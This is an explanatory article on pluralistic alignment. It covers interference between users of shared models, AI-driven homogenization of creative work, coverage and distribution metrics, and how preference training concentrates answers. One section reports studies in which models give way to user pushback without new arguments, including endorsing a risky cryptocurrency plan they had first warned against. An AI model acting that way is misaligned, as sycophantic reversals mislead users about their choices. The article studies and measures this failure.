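Few providers could afford a separate network for each user. When users share a network, a training step for one of them adjusts weights that produce everybody's answers. If a step of small size $\eta$ reduces user A's loss $L_A$, user B's loss changes by approximately

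$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, B gains as well. If they point in opposing directions, B loses.

Suppose a model has two weights, $\theta$, and computes a score $\theta\cdot z$, where the numbers $z$ describe the user and the prompt. It gives a detailed answer if the score is positive and a brief one if it is negative. User A has $z = (1, 0)$ and wants detail, while user B has $z = (0.6, 0.8)$ and wants brevity. With weights of $(-0.2, -0.1)$, both users score $-0.2$ and get brief answers, which suits only B. A training step on A's feedback then raises the first weight by 1. This raises A's score to 0.8 and B's to 0.4, so both users now get detailed answers, even though B wants brief ones.

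The model had the capacity to serve both users. Weights of $(0.8, -0.85)$ would give A detail and B brevity, but feedback from A alone doesn't favor them. Training on both users' feedback could find them. However, if the model had no information to tell A from B, their $z$ values would be identical and no weights would suit both. Measurements are needed to determine how strong such interference is in real language models.

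Whether optimizing for one user can hurt others depends on which parts of the system they share. In PAL, PReF and LoRE, fitting a newcomer's weights cannot hurt anyone else while the shared parts stay frozen, but retraining those parts can hurt other users.

Sharing can also help, as Kang's analysis of diverse users suggested. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) builds on the idea that diverse preferences can act as a training curriculum. Its method fits a reward model to each user and searches for personal policies that raise average satisfaction and do more for the users whom conventional training underserves.

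Users can affect one another more slowly through training data. In a second version of their model, Castro and colleagues let each generation of the AI learn from the previous generation's outputs. Since those outputs cluster around the average, the next AI is trained to assume less variety in what users want. Users with unusual tastes then have to work harder to explain what they want, fewer of them bother, and the outputs cluster more tightly. If everyone uses the AI and tastes have a bounded range, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If people can work without AI, those with the rarest tastes do so, and their work keeps some variety in the data, which prevents the collapse.

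### When the joint output matters

Some goals concern everyone's answers taken together. Suppose a model answers a survey question on behalf of two equally large groups, and 70% of one group and 60% of the other say yes. The model has these exact figures but cannot identify which people say no.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question for two equally large groups, in which 70% and 60% of people would say yes. If it always gives each group's most likely answer, it matches a random member of the first group 70% of the time and of the second 60%, for an average of 65%. But all of its answers are then yes, while only 65% of the population would say yes. If it instead samples answers in each group's true proportions, it matches a random member of the first group $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time and of the second $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$, for an average of 55%, and the expected share of yes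 answers is the correct 65%. Always giving the most likely answer therefore improves the average match with individuals by 10 percentage points but overstates the population's share of yes answers by 35.

The conflict arises because the model lacks information about individuals. If it could predict exactly who would say no, it would get both the individual answers and the total right. Until it can, the better policy depends on the use. Someone who wants a prediction of their own answer should get the most likely one, while a researcher simulating a population needs answers sampled in proportion to how common they are.

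Language models can learn to sample from the range of answers people give. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small language models on responses to three large social surveys. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. In the illustration, this rate is 58% and 52% for the real groups and 100% for the model that always says yes. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those in the survey data. After fine-tuning on enough data, all four came close to the human rate on all three surveys.

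### Better stories, less variety

Creative work also has a joint goal, because a plot is less valuable once many other people have used it. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence adventure stories. Some writers worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

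Access to one idea raised ratings for novelty by 5.4% and for usefulness (roughly, how suitable and publishable the story was) by 3.7%. Access to five raised novelty by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained little. But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its condition rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are only about 1% of the average score of around 90, but about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories by unaided writers.

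Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma: each writer has a reason to use AI, but together they produce a narrower range of stories. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, put a similar idea into a formula. If $X$ other people use the same model, a user's loss from crowding is

$$\gamma\,\big(1 - e^{-X\Delta}\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the value of standing out and $\Delta$ is how much more alike two of the model's outputs are than two people's. For smartphone slogans written by GPT-5.4, they estimate $\Delta = 0.331$.

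To illustrate with that figure, suppose 11 marketers each value standing out at 1 and would gain 0.97 from using the model if nobody else did. If the other ten also use it, each marketer loses about 0.963 to crowding, so each is still better off using it whatever the rest do. All 11 therefore use it, and their combined gain is 0.07, compared with 1.46 if only three had used it. The total is lower because each marketer, when deciding whether to use the model, ignores the crowding this causes for the others.

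Azad and Baten found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all produced less varied stories, slogans and uses for everyday objects than people did. They measured the models' raw outputs, so the formula applies to people's finished work only to the extent that the work keeps this similarity.

Later studies mostly support the original finding. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled experiments up to May 2025. AI assistance raised creativity by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of ideas by 0.86. The diversity figure is based on six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 participants. One of the four is Doshi and Hauser's own, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

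Studies of other tasks provide similar evidence. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's variety as essays by GPT-4. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a crowdsourcing challenge in which people working alone proposed more novel solutions, while AI-assisted solutions scored higher on feasibility and value. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a study of 52,000 chess players who improved with AI feedback but converged on similar opening moves.

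The loss of variety depends on how people use the AI. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, all the ideas on a given topic came from a single prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, ran one of those prompts 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91. When they used ten invented personas, the similarity between plots from different personas was 83. When 97 people wrote stories with or without these more varied plots, the assisted stories were no more alike than the others (90.1 and 90.2, against 90.6 without AI). The experiment was too small to show that AI had no effect, but its margin of error makes a rise as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found unlikely.

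Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, examined what happens as more people adopt the same AI. Let $D_H$ be the average difference between two people's unaided work, $D_A$ the same for two assisted pieces, and $D_{HA}$ the average difference between an unaided piece and an assisted one. If a fraction $x$ of people use the AI, the diversity of the whole collection is

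$$(1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x)\,D_{HA}.$$

Partial adoption can produce more variety than either no adoption or full adoption. For instance, if $D_H$ is 1, $D_A$ is 0.9 and $D_{HA}$ is 1.1, half adoption gives a variety of 1.025. Average quality, by contrast, changes linearly with $x$.

Nguyen and colleagues collected scientific hypotheses and short stories under several ways of dividing the work between people and AI, then simulated adoption by mixing work from separate groups. Copying the AI's answer raised quality the most and reduced variety the most. When the AI only suggested ideas and people wrote the final text, full adoption produced more varied hypotheses than people working alone, and only slightly less varied stories. Using five models and many personas increased variety in most settings, consistent with Azad and Baten's finding that a mix of personas helped in eight of nine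 tests. Because adoption was simulated, the study did not observe who would choose to use the AI.

All these experiments measure the diversity of outputs rather than population coverage. Readers rated the stories in Doshi and Hauser's study one at a time, and nobody asked whether the whole collection had something for every reader. A narrower set of better stories might still please more people. The experiments show that improving each person's work can make the collection more uniform, which is a loss wherever variety itself has value.

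### Which deployments break which condition

A private task with explicit settings comes closest to meeting the four conditions. An example is a summary that only one person will read, at a length they chose. Most products fail to meet at least one condition, and a popular chatbot with memory may meet none.

| Deployment | What fails | Who or what loses |
|---|---|---|
| One default model, or a short menu of models | Not every profile has its own policy | Groups whose favourite answer is not on offer |
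| A personal assistant that learns from a few choices | The provider has to guess profiles | Users who differ from the people the prior describes |
| A shared model retrained on everyone's feedback | Training for one user changes others' answers | Users whose feedback is missing from the latest update |
| Simulated survey respondents | The goal depends on all the answers together | The accuracy of the totals |
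| Writing and brainstorming tools | The value of an idea depends on how many others have it | The variety of the collection |

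## How can coverage of a whole population be measured?

When serving each user best does not serve the whole population best, a developer needs to score the system's outputs as a whole. The score can measure how much people benefit, how many viewpoints appear, or how closely the mix of answers matches the public's. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### The best answer available to each user

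Let $S$ be the set of answers or models on offer, and let $b_u(y)$ be user $u$'s benefit from $y$. The average best-available benefit is

$$B(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \max_{y\in S} b_u(y).$$

Because this metric takes a maximum over the answers in $S$, it scores the set as a whole, and a paraphrase of an answer already in $S$ adds nothing. Adding an answer to $S$ also never raises the score more than adding it to a subset of $S$, a property called submodularity. The regret of a portfolio applies the same idea but measures how far each user falls short of their own optimum.

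An average can hide a group that gets nothing, so some researchers report the worst-off group instead:

$$B_{\min}(S) = \min_g \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{u\in g}\max_{y\in S} b_u(y).$$

The score depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the groups are age bands, it may not reveal a loss that falls on people with one political view. And if there are many small groups, chance alone will make one of them look badly served.

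Both formulas assume that each user receives the answer that suits them best. In the earlier three-profile example, keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$ gave a mean benefit of 0.965. If the system instead picked between the two at random, the mean would be 0.48.

When everyone has to get the same answer, $S$ has one member, and the problem is to find an answer that opposing groups can both accept. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose first discarding any answer if an alternative would please one side more and the other no less, then choosing the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Without the first step, the rule could choose an answer that everybody hates, because such an answer has no gap.

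A test of the rule covered 20 divisive US issues and 7,434 participants. The type of answer that most often met the rule gave each side one short paragraph. On average, approval of these balanced answers differed by less than 5% between the two sides, and was less than 10% lower than people's approval of answers that took their own side. However, participants were rating replies to other people's questions, and they might be less patient with a balanced reply to their own.

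### Counting viewpoints

Let $O_H$ be the set of viewpoints that people hold or consider defensible, and $O_M$ the set that the model's answer presents. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting two fractions together:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}.$$

Suppose a model answers the car-free streets question with views A and B and a plan to ban all cars, which nobody in the city wants. Its coverage and validity are both 2/3. A model could raise its coverage by listing every proposal it can think of, but that would lower its validity.

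Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure coverage by asking people whether an answer represents them. For a question $x$, let $W(x)$ be the Overton window, the set of all reasonable viewpoints. The OvertonScore of a model $M$ is its average coverage over $n$ questions:

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y\in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\}, \qquad \text{OvertonScore}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Coverage}(M,x_i).$$

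The term $\mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\}$ is 1 if the model's answer represents viewpoint $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the share of people who hold it. On a question about gun control, for example, the study found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would have an unweighted score of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted score of 0.66.

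The study recruited 1,208 people in the US, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person responded to three of 60 questions, of which 15 were about politics and 45 about wider matters such as work, religion and family. They wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group stood for one viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 on average.

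The models scored 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1, with DeepSeek V3 highest and Gemma 3-27B lowest. Only Gemma differed significantly from the average. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight answers represents it, the score rises to 0.69. On the weighted version, the models averaged 0.48. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, more than every model except DeepSeek V3. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, but on the others DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last.

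A score of 0.4 may understate how many views the answers represented, because the test is stricter than the definition. The definition requires most holders of a view to feel represented, but the test uses their average rating. If three people in five rate an answer 5 and the other two rate it 1, most feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4 and the view counts as missing. The groups were also small. About 60 people answered each question and split into seven to ten groups on average, so a viewpoint held by 5% rests on about three people's ratings. Pooling eight models gives each small group eight chances to pass the threshold, so some of the rise to 0.69 is probably noise. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

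Stray and colleagues object that adding a perspective always improves an OvertonScore, even though it makes the answer longer and may annoy people who hold another view. This is true of the formula, but people in the study rated whole answers, so a long answer that made someone's view hard to find could have scored lower.

Human studies are slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted each person's rating of an answer from their written view and their ratings of other models' answers. On the 15 political questions, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the real ratings. Predicting each rating as the average of the person's other seven ratings gave 0.64.

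The headline rank correlation between human and automated scores for whole models is 0.88. But each test replaced the human ratings of one model and kept those of the other seven, which guarantees much of the agreement. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, largely because Gemini's predictions ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68. The human scores are close together, so small errors easily change the order, but developers should still be wary of using the automated version to choose between models.

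Measured coverage also depends on how finely researchers divide viewpoints. If a model covers viewpoints A and B but not C, its coverage is 2/3. If researchers split C into two viewpoints, coverage falls to 1/2. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) grouped human reviews both by topic and by perspective, which it defined as a combination of topics. With persona prompts, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics, but every model covered considerably fewer perspectives. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* avoids fixed categories by treating human answers as points in a space and looking for regions that the model's answers leave empty.

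### Which answers belong in the reference set?

Measuring coverage requires knowing which answers people find acceptable, and ordinary preference data may not show this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. They define the validity set $V(x)$ as all responses to a prompt $x$ that are acceptable under some legitimate cultural, historical, linguistic, regional or normative frame. A response can belong to $V(x)$ without being the most popular.

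A single-winner target works differently. It calculates the share of people who accept each response and keeps only the top one:

$$A(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(x,y), \qquad y^*\in\arg\max_y A(x,y),$$

where $u_i(x,y)$ is 1 if person $i$ accepts response $y$ and 0 otherwise. If $V(x)$ has two or more members, $y^*$ must leave at least one out. The training target then treats a valid runner-up the same way as a bad answer.

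Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge responses to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three responses and three judges, who could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three judges, so a single-winner target would have dropped a response with majority support.

This figure is weaker evidence of shared cultural perspectives than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If every judgement had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority accepted. The result shows that people often accept several answers when the format lets them, which a forced choice would hide. The evidence that the extra answers reflect coherent perspectives comes from participants' written reasons, but the paper gives only a few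 examples of these.

Majority support is also a poor stand-in for $V(x)$ because it excludes answers that only a minority finds acceptable, which a coverage metric should especially protect. The definition avoids this problem but requires someone to decide which frames are legitimate.

### Why diversity is not coverage

A model's answers can be diverse without covering the population. Suppose a model answers the car-free streets question in four ways, each a quarter of the time: ban all cars, put every road in a tunnel, move the shops out of town, or replace the streets with canals. Entropy, a common measure of diversity, is $-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$. The model's entropy is 2 bits, higher than the roughly 1.49 bits for the city's split of 50%, 30% and 20%, but its coverage is zero because nobody wants any of its answers. A model that always answers A has zero entropy but matches what half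 the city wants.

Some training objectives reward diversity as a proxy for coverage. *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds an entropy-based term to the total approval that a set of responses receives. This term rewards spreading probability over more answers, even ones nobody wants. The approval term is a plain sum, so it doesn't correct for overlap. If approval means matching a resident's first choice, statement A and its paraphrase get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while A and B get only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, even though they serve more people.

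Coverage can also rise while diversity falls. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that alignment shifts models towards longer, more similar responses, each containing information that the original model spread over several samples.

### Comparing answer frequencies

Researchers use several distances to check distributional pluralism. For a population distribution $P$ and a model distribution $Q$, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence are

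$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|, \qquad \mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\bar P) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\bar P), \quad \bar P = \frac{P+Q}{2}.$$

Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far they would have to move. If $K$ answers lie on a scale with equal steps, it is

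$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)|,$$

where $F(k)$ is the combined share of the first $k$ answers. Here are three hypothetical models of the city, whose true shares are 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. The Jensen–Shannon figures use base-2 logarithms.

| Model's shares (A, B, C) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.2 | 0.118 | 0.2 |
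| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.2 | 0.112 | 0.4 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.2 |

Total variation is the same for all three models. Jensen–Shannon divergence is much lower for the third model, which still gives every answer. Wasserstein distance is highest for the second, which moves the share of people who want to keep current access all the way to the opposite end of the scale. But you can't tell from any one of these numbers that two of the models never give answer C, so Wu and Bodhwani advise checking for missing answers separately.

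The measured distance between a model's answers and a population's also depends on how researchers obtain the two distributions. A model's first-token probabilities, its sampled answers and the percentages it states when asked can all differ. The human shares are estimates too. If 20% of a population holds a view, a random survey of 100 people can easily put the share anywhere between 12% and 28%.

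A good match for the whole population can hide large errors about its parts. In the earlier example of a model that swaps two groups' figures, total variation is 0 overall but 0.6 within each group. In general, if group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population,

$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(\sum_g w_gP_g,\ \sum_g w_gQ_g\Big) \le \sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{TV}(P_g,Q_g).$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel on the left but not on the right. If the overall distance is large, the model must therefore misrepresent at least one group, but a small overall distance doesn't show how well the model represents any group.

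Even if we check each group separately, a model can score well while missing the differences between groups. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another say yes, and the model predicts 50% for both. Total variation is only 0.05 in each country, but the model misses the entire 10-point gap between them.

### What one user sees

Users don't see a distribution of answers. They see one conversation. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a model can therefore look pluralistic across all its users while simply agreeing with each of them. If a share $p(v)$ of users holds view $v$, the model's overall distribution is

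$$P_M(y) = \sum_v p(v)\,P_M(y\mid v).$$

A model that always repeats the user's view has $P_M(y) = p(y)$, which matches the population perfectly. If people enjoy agreement, its best-available benefit would be perfect too. But nobody in the car-free streets example would hear an argument they didn't already accept.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose the Pluralistic Repair Score (PRS) to detect this. It looks at the set $T_P$ of turns in which the model replies to a user who has pushed back without offering new evidence or arguments:

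$$\mathrm{PRS} = \frac{1}{|T_P|}\sum_{t\in T_P} S_t\,G_t\,\tilde R_t.$$

$S_t$ is 1 if the reply acknowledges that a view is partial or one of several, and $G_t$ is 1 if it names an opposing view or conflicting evidence. $\tilde R_t$ is 1 if the model keeps its position with reasons or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 if its reasons look mixed, and 0 if it gives way to pressure. In one example, the model warns a user against putting an emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency, then endorses the plan when the user insists. The two replies together contain both views, but the score is 0.

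Outside annotators coded replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 198 two-turn conversations and from GPT-4o in 100 of the same conversations. Claude moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of conversations and GPT-4o in 81.4%. Of the replies that changed position, annotators judged that 18.4% of Claude's and 11.2% of GPT-4o's did so for good reasons, while 49.1% and 62.3%, respectively, simply gave way. The average PRS was 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-4o. Scores were highest on factual disputes and lowest on questions about relationships.

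The PRS figures are doubtful. The product is zero whenever $S_t$ is zero, so the average can't exceed the share of replies that acknowledge a view's limits. For Claude's second replies that share was 11.6%, so an average of 0.21 is impossible under the published formula. The separate rates are more informative, but they probably exaggerate the problem. In a third of the prompts the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it wasn't necessarily a fault, and annotators had to code ambiguous changes as giving way. Both models are also old now. The study shows that the failure occurs but doesn't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

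Both levels can be measured, and Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that coverage metrics remain necessary. A model could get a perfect PRS by defending the same narrow set of views to everyone, politely and with good reasons. Coverage metrics can also apply to single conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) break people's comments into separate claims and check how many of them a model's answer covers. They found that coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed.

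Progress at one level, whether the individual user or the whole population, may help at the other. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a training method based on plural preferences and found less sycophancy than with the alternatives on all four of its datasets. On a dataset of personal conflicts told from both sides, models trained with the method were the least likely to tell both narrators that they had done nothing wrong.

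A benchmark could combine the two levels by including a neutral version of each question and a version for each view that a user might state. If a model covers all three views, A, B and C, when asked neutrally but only A when the user supports A, its coverage falls from 1 to 1/3. That is a serious failure if the user is trying to decide what they think about car-free streets, but it is what they wanted if they asked for help with a speech in favour of A.

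## Does preference training make a model's answers more alike?

A model can cover several views in reply to a neutral question only if it can still express them after training. Preference training may make it lose some of them, because the closed-form optimum increases the majority view's share of answers even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

### How a small majority becomes a large one

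Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards then satisfy $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.6$, so $r_A - r_B = \log(0.6/0.4) = \log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The optimum multiplies the starting model's odds by the exponential of this difference over $\lambda$. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

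When the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, training on a 60/40 preference for A produces odds of $1.5^{1/\lambda}$ in favor of A. At $\lambda = 1$ the odds stay at 1.5, so the trained model gives A 60% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the odds rise to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so it gives A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, which derives this result, puts the usual range of $\lambda$ at 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model gives A.

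| People who prefer A | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A 51% majority could easily be noise. If people hardly care which of two synonyms a model uses, a tiny accidental lead for one can nearly eliminate the other. But amplifying the majority is useful when disagreement comes from mistakes, because it works like a majority vote. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* trained models on a dataset whose raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably in large part through random error, and suggests that overweighting the majority somewhat helps with such data. However, the formula treats a split over values the same way as one caused by careless clicking.

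The value $\lambda = 1$ is neutral only when the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by ten, so a developer who rescales rewards before reinforcement learning also changes the amplification. The table applies to DPO without adjustment, because DPO fits its implicit reward directly to the comparisons.

Reward models also score answers differently when no majority of people prefers one. *Diverging Preferences* found an average gap of 1.22 points even where annotators were divided, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ a gap of that size would make one answer about 200,000 times as likely as the other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating much less well among answers that people rated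 about equally. Some of that drop is inevitable, because any correlation shrinks when the answers barely differ in quality, but it is consistent with reward models favoring some answers over others that people rate about the same.

### Is the KL penalty to blame?

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximizing expected reward causes mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few of its possible outputs, and that the penalty works against it. The algebra supports the second account of the cause, since without a penalty the model would always give the answer preferred by a majority, even one of 51%.

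But the penalty is an awkward tool for preserving variety, because it does two jobs at once:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]}_{\text{distance from the starting model's habits}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(\pi)}_{\text{entropy of the new model}}.$$

Subtracting $\lambda$ times this quantity rewards the new model both for giving answers that are likely under the starting model and for spreading its answers out. Raising $\lambda$ to get more variety therefore also keeps the model closer to the starting model, which sacrifices some of what the training was meant to achieve. *Diverse Preference Learning* addresses this by giving the two terms separate weights.

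Tying the trained model to the starting model can itself suppress a view. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term **preference collapse** for cases where a model virtually disregards minority preferences after training. They trace it to a lopsided starting model, which can bias the trained model even at $\lambda = 1$ and with a perfect reward model. Suppose the starting model gives answer A only 1% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it. At $\lambda = 1$, the trained model's odds for A are $1.5/99$, so it still gives the majority's preferred answer only about 1.5% of the time.

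Lowering $\lambda$ weakens the starting model's influence but strengthens the amplification. In the same example, the model gives A 37% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 97% at $\lambda = 0.05$, passing the correct 60% at about $\lambda = 0.081$. A question with different starting odds would need a different value, so no single $\lambda$ can produce the correct shares for every question. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same general family does not remove the bias.

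Xiao and colleagues' evidence that starting models are this lopsided is less convincing. They sampled two answers to each prompt from two older open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the answers' probabilities. The starting model usually put nearly all the weight on one of the two, while the reward model divided it more evenly. They suspect that length explains this, since every extra word lowers the probability of a text. But the probability of a viewpoint is the combined probability of all the texts that express it, and there are countless ways to argue for, say, car-free streets. Two particular paragraphs can therefore differ a millionfold in probability even when the views they express are equally common.

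Later writers use the term "preference collapse" more loosely. Halpern and colleagues apply it whenever strong optimization concentrates probability on a few high-reward answers, which includes the amplification in the table.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw the general conclusion that the training objective itself favors a narrow model, so a better training algorithm would only reach that narrow target more reliably. They also argue that in KL-regularized training, the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards relative to the starting probabilities matter more than the direction of the KL divergence. This contradicts the common belief that the usual "reverse" form picks out one good answer while the "forward" form covers all of them.

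*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out a further problem, which arises when rewards are equal. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem by one correct method 45% of the time, solves it by another correct method 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. A checking program gives both correct methods the same reward. At a small $\lambda$, the errors vanish and the two methods end up at 90% and 10%. The model's answers are then less varied overall, but only because it has stopped making mistakes. Lowering $\lambda$ further never helps the rarer method catch up with the common one, because equal rewards preserve their starting ratio of 9 to 1.

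### Three things "more alike" can mean

All of this concerns an exact optimum that real training only approaches, so we can't infer from it how much variety models lose in practice. It is also unclear what to measure, because people who worry about homogenization often conflate three claims: that a model's answers become less varied in wording or meaning, that fewer viewpoints appear in them, and that the model serves people with minority preferences worse.

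Each can be true without the others. A model that always gives the same paragraph setting out all three positions on car-free streets has almost no variety in its answers but leaves out no viewpoint. A model that argues for expansion by default may still serve an opponent well if it writes a good case for keeping current access when asked. Most of the measurements concern variety.

### Which stage of training removes the variety?

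An early, much-cited study by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both across repeated answers to one prompt and across different prompts. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the same study found no meaningful difference on instruction following. The study did not determine how much of the narrowing in a modern model comes from preference training and how much from the training stages before and after it.

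In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could examine each training stage separately because the developers of Olmo 3 published the model at every stage. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, from summaries and code to stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average distance between the sentence embeddings of the 16 answers. These embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

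The versions come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. Models in the Think line are trained to reason at length before answering, while those in the Instruct line answer directly. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning or preference training. The figures below give each version's diversity as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over all 15 tasks.

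| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training accounts for 23 of the 66 points that Instruct lost and for hardly any of Think's net loss. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss in both lines. That stage has no reward and no KL penalty, so the amplification formula can't explain the loss there. Karouzos and colleagues point instead to the data: Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by just two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider mix of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrow Think model and recovered about 40% of the lost diversity, which suggests that broader data can undo some of the narrowing.

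Preference training mattered more for Instruct than for Think. Karouzos and colleagues say this is because Think had little diversity left to lose. That explains only part of the difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of the diversity Instruct still had (about 37%) than of what Think had (about 11%). The two lines also used different preference data, and Instruct's included pairs judged by a GPT model. The comparison covers different training routes within one model family at one size, and other families may divide the loss differently.

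On a story-writing task, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by vocabulary alone, the model would have seemed more varied. A language-model judge preferred both lines' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety on this task but won only about half its comparisons.

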